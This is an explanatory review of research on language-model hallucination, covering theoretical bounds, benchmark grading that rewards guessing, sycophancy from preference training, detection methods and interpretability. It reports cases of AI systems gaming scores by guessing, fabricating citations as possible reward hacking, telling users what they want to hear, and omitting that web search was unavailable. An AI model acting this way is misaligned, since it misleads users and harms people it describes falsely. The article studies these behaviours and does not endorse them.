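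They also raised miscalibration deliberately. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples shifted probability towards statements the model had seen and away from new combinations. This reduced hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text, and this may increase hallucinations. The experiments used bigram models and language models fine-tuned on artificial mixtures of data, so the size of the effect in a full pretraining run remains uncertain. Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the paper tests, reviewed it.

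### Errors that more facts would not prevent

Missing facts are one source of sorting mistakes, and another is a model that is unsuited to the task. The general bound applies to mistakes from any source. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, and other assistants gave numbers as high as 7. The question contained the information needed to answer it, but a language model receives the word as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

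For questions with exactly one valid answer and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound:

err ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

Here C is the number of possible answers, and opt is the lowest sorting error that any model of the given type can achieve with any cut-off. The paper's example is a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the two before it. It must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The two preceding words are "out of" in both cases, so the model cannot distinguish them. With C = 2 and opt = 1/2, at least half of its answers are wrong however much text it learns from. This bound also covers yes-or-no questions, for which the singleton theorem gave no useful bound.

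Unfamiliar prompts are another cause. Some models answer wrongly when asked whether a pound of lead outweighs a pound of feathers, perhaps because the question is rare in the training text and resembles more common ones with a different answer. Kalai and colleagues note that unfamiliar prompts may also partly explain errors in counting letters, though R1's success at that task suggests that the type of model matters more.

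Some answers are also too hard to compute. For example, if an encryption scheme is secure, no feasible calculation can recover a message without the key, so even an extremely capable system can only guess or say that it does not know. Real training text also contains false statements, which a model can reproduce.

Models also make mistakes about people whose details they can state correctly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models with descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, apart from one fact that excluded one of them. In an illustrative prompt, the model must decide whether a physicist who contributed to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The words "special relativity" favour Einstein, although the sentence excludes him. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and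 DeepSeek models, tested on 2,925 questions without web access, had error rates from 2.50% to 37.23%. Many of the errors involved facts that the model gave correctly when asked about them separately.

Hu and colleagues explain this error by frequency. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer rise as its association becomes more common in the training text relative to that of the right answer. This result depends on the strong assumption that the wording of the prompt does not itself shift the balance between the two answers. They accept that a model can avoid the error when training has taught it how the two cues relate. The experiment is more persuasive than the theorem, and it means that a model can also give a well-documented person somebody else's biography.

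### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the strongest claim of inevitability. It assumes a ground truth f that gives exactly one correct output for every possible input. It defines a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, the model's output differs from f's for at least one input.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique that Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It arranges all the models that a program could list in a table, with a row for each model at each stage of its training and a column for each possible input. It then defines f so that f's answer to input 1 differs from the answer in row 1, its answer to input 2 differs from the answer in row 2, and so on down the diagonal. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one input. If f's answer to each input n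 instead differs from the answers in all of rows 1 to n, every model is wrong about infinitely many inputs.

The mathematics is correct, but Xu and colleagues construct the function f to contradict the models. Its existence shows that no language model can learn every computable function, but not that a model must fail on birthdays or any other particular subject. Their practical examples require heavy computation, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet, which means more than a billion strings when n is 30. They acknowledge that the theory does not explain errors on problems within a model's computational ability, and stating a birthday is well within that ability.

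A model can also be wrong about infinitely many inputs and still have a tiny error rate, if people rarely enter those inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues reply along these lines in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025). By contrast, *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) assumes an open world, in which a model keeps receiving inputs that its training did not cover. This is closer to the case of a private individual, whose details are simple but missing from the training data.

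#### Declining to answer

None of these arguments implies that a system must answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by using a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though a base model that always says "I don't know", or only recites error-free training documents, would make no false statements either. Such models avoid errors by failing to match the distribution of text, which is the aim of pretraining.

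Xu and colleagues concede much of this. Their formal definition counts "I don't know" as an error unless f prescribes it, but in their discussion they grant that a model may refuse any number of questions and that one which never answers never hallucinates. They limit the conclusion to "useful" models, which eventually answer some question outside their training data. They also say that the theorem does not apply to a model that receives outside knowledge, for instance through a search engine. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the titles suggest. A model that has to answer every question from its parameters will sometimes be wrong, but a system that can decline or look things up can avoid errors, though it may have to decline often.

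#### Does the fault lie in the architecture?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, attribute hallucinations to the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, and reject the idea that better incentives could teach a model when to decline to answer. A transformer continues text using statistical relations between tokens and has no access to the things the words refer to. Where the training text is sparse, it adds whatever keeps the text coherent. In their view, a low token probability means that a wording is rare in the training text, not that the model recognises a lack of knowledge. Training might make inventions rarer but would not remove the mechanism that produces them.

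Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that the network cannot check a statement against the world, but that does not prevent it from abstaining. They accept that a model can learn to produce "I don't know" as a pattern, since it is also a sequence of tokens, but they doubt that the model can tell when that answer is appropriate. Models do have some signal of this, though an imperfect one. Base models show some calibration, and Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activations helped to predict whether its answers were accurate. In the *Nature* paper's experiment, four frontier models abstained more often when the instructions offered more credit for doing so.

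The bounds also apply to any model that fits the distribution of its training text, whether or not it is a transformer. Miao and Kearns found the predicted pattern in bigram models, which have a completely different design. A new architecture might well fix letter counting, but it would not let a model learn someone's birthday if nobody wrote it down.

Ackermann and Emanuilov propose a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each proposed answer against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the answer fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. This result supports adding an outside check, but it also shows that a system containing a transformer can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. The oracle's usefulness depends on what the store contains. If the store has no entry for a warehouse clerk, the oracle would presumably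 block true statements about him along with false ones.

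## Why does a model guess rather than say it does not know?

An assistant that declined whenever it lacked information would make few false statements about people such as Tomas V., the fictional warehouse clerk. Assistants sometimes say "I don't know", but they also supply birthdays, employers and references without any basis. Pretraining explains why a base model invents these details, but not why assistants still do so after post-training, when developers could teach them to decline. One likely reason is that most tests give no credit for declining. Another is that the people whose preferences steer post-training may favour a confident answer over an admission of ignorance, though researchers disagree about how much this matters.

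### Grading that rewards guesses

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are graded like an exam without negative marking. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues state formally that abstaining is never a model's best response under such grading, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

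It is easy to prove that guessing raises a model's expected score on a test that counts only correct answers, but it can also produce many false statements about people. If a test asks for the birthdays of 365 strangers and a model guesses every time, on average it gets one right and makes 364 false statements. It still scores higher than a model that declines every question. In a less extreme case, two models each know 70 answers out of 100. One declines the other 30 questions, while the second guesses and gets three of them right. The second model scores 73 and makes 27 false statements, while the first scores 70 and makes none.

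Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks grade a model that declines to answer. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which ask difficult academic questions, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software. The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Four of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, which may accept a wrong answer if it is convincing.

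Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a separate hallucination test would change little. They contrast hallucination with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A single test can discourage that habit because dropping the word does not lower scores on other tests, whereas abstaining loses points on nearly all of them. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

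This argument gives a test-taker's best strategy, but not how much of a real model's guessing comes from tests. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores, so tests plausibly encourage guessing. However, the preprint does not compare otherwise identical models trained under different grading rules. The *Nature* experiment showed that finished models respond to a scoring rule in the prompt, but their usual tendency to guess may have other causes.

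### Confidence targets

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to write the scoring rule into each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a stated threshold. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. The expected score of an answer with a probability p of being right is then

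p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the rule works out as follows:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
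| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

The preprint gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would score higher on average than saying "I don't know" at any confidence above two-thirds.

India's JEE entrance exam, earlier versions of the American SAT and some hallucination tests have penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to do the same, and to state how confident a model must be before it should answer. A single model can then adapt to each stated threshold. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious to make the model, and no imperfect model will be best under every penalty. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, at every threshold, it answers when its confidence is higher and abstains when it is lower. An auditor can test this by comparing correct and wrong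 answers across thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

The threshold t is difficult to choose for statements about people. A threshold of 0.75 allows answers that have almost a one-in-four chance of being wrong. That may be acceptable in a quiz, but hardly for a claim that someone has a criminal conviction. A threshold of 0.99 would deduct 99 points for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the question, the application and the users. Their scheme therefore gives the same penalty to a wrong birthday and an invented conviction. It also doesn't account for the fact that the person harmed is often not the user, who may be quite happy with a quick guess.

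Confidence targets help only when a model has some sign that it might be wrong, and not every error comes from a lack of knowledge. Hu and colleagues tested models on everyday choices that included a tempting but irrelevant cue. In one example, somebody wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car must be there to be washed. On 500 such questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. Allowing the models to abstain might not have prevented these mistakes, because the questions already contained the information needed to answer them.

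### Training on human preferences

Preference training steers an assistant towards the kinds of answer that human raters choose. Suppose somebody asks for Tomas's date of birth. One answer is "12 March 1987", and the other explains that no reliable source gives the date. A rater who does not check may find the precise date more useful. If many raters choose this way, training makes the assistant more likely to give precise dates.

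Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, review evidence for parts of this chain. Sharma and colleagues found that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, and that five assistants showed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Si and colleagues found that people rely too much on confidently worded wrong answers. Müller and colleagues add that an assistant that changes its answer after an objection may be accommodating the user rather than correcting an error.

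Agreeableness can also lead an assistant to repeat a user's mistake about someone else. If a user wrongly believes that Tomas was in prison and asks when he left, an agreeable assistant may supply a year. Some developers test for this with false-premise questions, which assume something untrue. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of Anthropic's test report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had an honesty rate of 80.0% on such questions. The older Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76.0%, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 reached 56.7%.

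Whether preference training increases hallucination overall is disputed. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. A rater can recognise a popular myth and mark it down, but cannot recognise a stranger's invented birthday without looking it up. Preference training might therefore remove myths while leaving invented personal details in place, or even making them more common. This conjecture would explain why studies of different questions reach different conclusions.

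People are also somewhat sensitive to misleading confidence. Müller and colleagues had 193 participants write prompts likely to provoke hallucinations and then rate the replies on a scale from −1 to +1. The average was 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for non-deceptive presentation. These ratings are impressions, since nobody checked whether the replies were true. The participants also knew they were looking for faults, unlike a rater working through hundreds of ordinary comparisons.

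### An experiment with fake citations

Citations are a good test case because a reference either exists or does not. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked whether models invent citations because training rewards answers that look well supported. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to capture. If graders favour answers with sources but never look the sources up, a fake source earns the same reward as a real one. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model, which makes it harder to choose an analysis to suit the results.

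The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concern well-known works, and another third concern real works that few people have cited. The rest have no correct citation, so any reference a model offers is fake. Twelve model versions answered every question. They come from three open models, OLMo 2 and two sizes of Tülu 3, each tested as a base model and after each of three successive stages of post-training.

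Each version answered every question under four sets of instructions:

- the question alone
- a request for at least two academic citations
- a note that admitting uncertainty is better than guessing
- a request for a long answer, with no mention of sources.

This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Software looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web access examined those it could not confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake, so answers without citations counted as free of fabrication.

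In the post-trained versions, asking for citations raised the share of fabricated answers from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a long answer produced a share of about 45%, so length alone does not explain the increase. In the base models, asking for citations lowered the share from 9.0% to 0.8%. Base models rarely cited anything, so this drop does not mean they are more honest. Only 5.3% of answers from the OLMo 2 base model contained a citation, compared with 76.3% from the final version.

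The size of the effect depends on how Naboulsi checked the citations. The figures above include a correction made after a hand check showed that the database search had accepted some fake references as real. Under the originally registered rules, the increase in post-trained versions was smaller, from 31.7% to 57.2%. When Naboulsi added three more versions, the increase in post-trained models barely changed, but one new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, showed a similar increase, from 47.8% to 71.7%, which Naboulsi could not explain.

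#### Is it reward hacking?

One of Naboulsi's predictions failed. If reward was the cause, post-training should have increased fabrication most for real but obscure works, where a model probably cannot recall the reference but can produce a plausible one. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final versions, but it rose by a similar amount for well-known works. With only twelve versions, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

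Most of the rise in fabricated answers came before preference training. Compared with the base models, the odds of a fabricated answer were about 10 times higher after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies. They were about 17 times higher after preference training and did not rise further in the final stage. Models may therefore fabricate answers largely because they imitate replies that contain references. In related work cited by Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on new facts first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

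Naboulsi also built an automatic grader that scored answers only on surface features, such as the number and format of citations, without checking whether the citations existed. It scored the post-trained answer higher in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% of pairs with equal numbers of citations, so it was mostly rewarding quantity. A reward system that fails to check citations could therefore encourage fabrication, but the experiment did not examine the rewards that developers actually used.

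Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. A post-trained model would produce much the same results if it were simply obeying the instruction to cite sources and inventing them when it could not recall any. Researchers would have to change the reward during training to separate these explanations. The exact rates are also uncertain, because the automated checks caught about 78% of the fakes in a hand-labelled sample and Naboulsi alone supplied the labels. The study covered models with 8 to 72 billion parameters and included no leading commercial model.

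When the instructions said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, the share of answers with any citation fell to 31.9%, from 67.7% for the question alone. A user who wants sources can reduce the risk of invented references by telling the assistant it may say that it has none, though this may also suppress some real ones.

### How often current models answer wrongly

Published hallucination rates range from about 1% to over 70%, largely because each is a percentage of something different. The clearest current figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health, business and software. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with refusals counting as zero, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. Its hallucination rate measures how often a model gives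 a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or a refusal, when it fails to give the correct one.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% correct answers and a net score of 67, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Fable 5.1 had 67% correct and a net score of 43 on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The other figures in this table are calculated from these scores and are approximate because of rounding.

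| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong answers among replies that were not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

Fable 5.2 answered far more questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but apparently did not decline to answer more often. The two sets of questions may differ, since in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. Models have also clearly improved since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, when the best models scored only slightly above zero, with barely more right answers than wrong ones.

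A model can be more accurate than its competitors and still guess often. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucinations. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of only 4%, but a low rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that refused every question would score 0%.

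Anthropic found the same trade-off when it tested two versions of its Claude Mythos model on factual questions, without giving them access to sources. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers, but also more incorrect ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though a benchmark that counts only correct answers would have ranked it higher. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

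For a private individual, the hallucination rate is more informative than the accuracy score. A model is unlikely to know the right answer to most questions about Tomas, so whether it declines to answer matters more. Even so, the 57% rate is not an estimate of how often Fable 5.2 would invent something about him, because a model may be better at detecting an unfamiliar name than a legal rule it only half remembers. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports a test of obscure facts, with questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. On that test, Claude Mythos Preview said it was unsure in 55.2% of cases and was wrong in 12.1%.

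#### Questions about people

OpenAI's PersonQA tests models on publicly available facts about people. Anand, writing for the AI company AIMon, collected OpenAI's results from early 2025. GPT-4.5 answered 78% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 19%, while the smaller o4-mini had rates of 36% and 48%. It is unclear from Anand's table whether the hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of those the model attempted. In the first case, o4-mini declined about 16% of the questions; in the second, about 31%. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on many subjects, o4-mini answered 20% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 79%, so it declined at most one question in twenty.

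These models are well over a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But the hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains no PersonQA result. It instead reports results on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged mistake. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually difficult, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary use. PersonQA covers facts that are already public, so it is a poor guide to errors about people with almost no public record.

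FActScore measures factual errors in generated biographies by breaking each biography into individual claims and checking them. With web browsing enabled, five models from the GPT-5 generation and the previous one got between 1.0% and 5.7% of claims wrong, according to a chart from OpenAI. Even at an error rate of 1% per claim, a biography with 30 claims has about a 26% chance of containing at least one false statement, if errors are independent.

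#### With and without web search

According to OpenAI figures reported in *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), up to 5.8% of responses from GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, contained incorrect information with browsing and 10.9% without it. Browsing therefore roughly halved the share of faulty responses. The news site Aigazine gives an error rate of 0.8% for the same model, but this is a share of individual claims rather than of responses. The article on Opus 4.7 also mislabels Anthropic's scores of around 90% as "input hallucination rates", although they measure honest replies.

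Specialised tools with search can hallucinate more often. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Naboulsi, found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, even though they searched a case law database before answering. Comparing these rates with the GPT-5.2 figures would be misleading, because legal research questions are harder than typical chat requests and a different team judged the answers.

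Search can also fail without the user noticing. OpenAI gave models a task that would normally require a web search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final message did not mention that search was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a model leaves it out, a user who asked about a neighbour may think the reply is based on a web search.

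## What happens inside a model when it fabricates, and can it be detected?

Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside neural networks, has found part of the mechanism that determines whether an assistant answers a question or declines it. This mechanism depends largely on whether the model recognises a name, and a model can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants.

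### Familiar and unfamiliar names

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a combination of a few active components out of many thousands. Many of these components, called features, respond to something recognisable, such as a city or an apology. Researchers can add a feature to the activations or remove it to see whether the answer changes, a technique called steering.

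In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two small open models from Google, and to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They tested the models on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to names such as Michael Jordan, San Francisco and *12 Angry Men*. Another responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. Both features distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were active more often and the known-name features less often.

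When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined a question about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise said it could not identify, but across all the questions this reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The interventions were also large, about twice the normal size of the activations in the layers where they were applied.

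The features seem to affect recall itself. In Gemma, certain later parts of the network normally copy facts from the position of the name to the position where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made these parts draw less on the name, even when the model knew it well. The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training therefore probably linked refusal to a distinction between known and unknown names that already existed in the base model.

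### The default refusal in Claude

A few months later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) traced how such features strengthen or weaken one another as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produces a particular word. When the prompt was not formatted as a conversation, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but in a conversation it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

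The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so the model refuses by default. A well-known name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress that group and let the model output "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed these features for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical".

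Some interventions did not work as expected. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most effects appeared only when the interventions were strong, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words.

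#### When a half-familiar name misfires

The same circuit can also explain an error that the researchers did not induce. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features substantially, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of their co-authors.

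Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model could not supply a correct title. If this case is typical, the people most at risk of invented details are those with a modest public presence, rather than complete strangers such as Tomas V., the fictional clerk. A local politician or a researcher might be in this position, as might someone who shares a name with a celebrity. This extrapolates from one example in one model that is now two years old.

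### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked at individual neurons, the single computing units in a network's layers, instead of features. They asked six open models questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, ten times each. For each model they kept 1,000 questions with ten correct answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones, leaving out refusals. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the actual answer. For each neuron, the researchers then calculated how much it contributed to its layer's output at those words:

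contribution of neuron j = ‖hⱼ‖ ÷ ‖h‖

Here h is the layer's output, hⱼ is the part that comes from neuron j, and the bars denote vector length. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to separate false answers from everything else. A penalty on the classifier's weights pushed most of them to zero, leaving only the most useful neurons. Those with positive weights, which are more active in false answers, are the H-neurons. They make up 1 to 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

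The table shows the percentage of answers the classifier sorted correctly. The figures in brackets are for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | General trivia (TriviaQA) | Biomedicine (BioASQ) | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
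| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The last column comes from questions about things that do not exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". The honest reply to such a question is a refusal, so the high scores may partly reflect the classifier's ability to distinguish refusals from answers. That would explain why random neurons reached 81% in Mistral 7B. For Llama 3.1 8B, the H-neurons scored below chance.

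#### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Amplifying them generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise (that cats have feathers, for example), to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. Suppressing them had the opposite effect. The changes were larger in the smaller models and did not always go in one direction. As amplification increased, Gemma 3 4B gave in to objections more often at first and then less often.

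Gao and colleagues therefore interpret hallucination as one form of over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. This interpretation fits the findings on agreeable assistants in the previous section, but one of the four tests supports it only weakly. In that test, they counted a model as over-compliant if it answered according to a false document the user had supplied. Under Bang and colleagues' definition, the model would have hallucinated if it had ignored the document.

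The H-neurons appear to originate in pretraining. Classifiers trained on the finished assistants also separated true from false answers in the corresponding base models, better than chance in all six cases. In most of the models, post-training changed the weights of the H-neurons less than those of other neurons. Post-training can still affect how often a model fabricates, as Naboulsi's citation experiment showed, but it seems to act on a signal already present after pretraining.

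#### Two replications

Later studies support the prediction more than the idea of special hallucination neurons. They report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The classifier detected hallucinations with an AUROC from 0.61 on ordinary web questions to 0.97 on biomedical ones. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma were strongly correlated with neurons that the procedure had not selected, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The classifier seems to pick arbitrarily from large groups of similar neurons.

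Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia in Gemma, and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues take these small but statistically significant drops as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. However, they counted refusals as wrong, so the drops could reflect more false answers or more admissions of ignorance. They also did not test whether the intervention damaged the models' general abilities.

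Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers on one subject and tested them on others, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a subject but only 0.563 across subjects. The table above shows good results on biomedicine, but that test, BioASQ, asks for short facts, as TriviaQA does. Several of Vaddi and Vaddi's tests require a judgement, such as whether a piece of code is vulnerable or an action is wrong. A wrong judgement is a mistake but not really a fabrication, so some of the failure to transfer is unsurprising. The failure still matters for automated profiles, which combine facts about a person with judgements, because a detector developed on trivia may be of little use when a model rates an applicant as unreliable.

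### Comparing repeated answers

Detectors that compare answers do not need access to the model's activations. The best known uses semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers to one question vary in meaning. Once the software has grouped the answers by meaning, as in Farquhar and colleagues' study, semantic entropy in its simplest form is

H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers with meaning c. Suppose somebody asks a model ten times which offence Tomas committed. If all ten answers are fraud, the entropy is 0. With eight for fraud and two for burglary it is about 0.5, and with ten different offences it is about 2.3. The detector flags any result above a chosen threshold.

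Vaddi and Vaddi's review of detection methods describes SelfCheckGPT, a variant for longer texts that generates several versions of a text and looks for content that varies between them. All such methods multiply the computation required. To avoid this, Kossen and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations during a single answer, and it detected errors about as well as repeated sampling.

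Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that an assistant repeats consistently, such as a fraud conviction taken from the misprinted news article. Darshan and colleagues found that inventions can be stable too. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports false answers that had high probability and low semantic entropy even though the model had the correct knowledge. No threshold cleanly separated true from false answers, because the models also gave many correct answers with low certainty. Asking a different model can expose some stable errors, but not errors that the models share.

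### Reading the activations

A probe, such as the H-neuron classifier, is a small classifier that looks for signs of an error in a model's activations. Ferrando and colleagues found another signal in the chat version of the older Gemma 2B. A single feature, measured just before the model began to answer, separated questions it answered correctly from those it got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. The test excluded questions about basketball players because the model declined to answer almost all of them. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to passages about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

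Probes take little compute and can flag an answer before the user sees it. But published results tend to come from favourable conditions. Cavus and colleagues used only questions that a model got right every time or never, and the tests in *H-Neurons* contained equal numbers of true and false answers. In practice most statements are true, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 statements are false, and a probe flags 80% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones. It flags 40 false statements and 190 true ones, so more than four out of five alarms are wrong.

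Written reasoning can also make errors harder to detect. Cheng and colleagues, whose study Vaddi and Vaddi cite, found that standard detectors did worse when a model reasoned step by step before answering, possibly because this spreads the signal over a longer text. Most leading models now reason this way. Probes also require access to the model's activations. For a commercial assistant, usually only the developer has that access, so neither the user nor the person the output describes can run a probe.

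### Checking against sources

A detector can also ignore the model's confidence and look for evidence. Like FActScore, it divides the answer into separate claims. It then searches for documents on each claim and judges whether they support it, contradict it or do not mention it. Because the evidence comes from outside the model, this approach can catch a false claim even when the model is fully confident and repeats it every time. This is consistent with the tests by Kim and colleagues, in which outside knowledge corrected more of the errors that no rewording could fix than uncertainty-based methods did.

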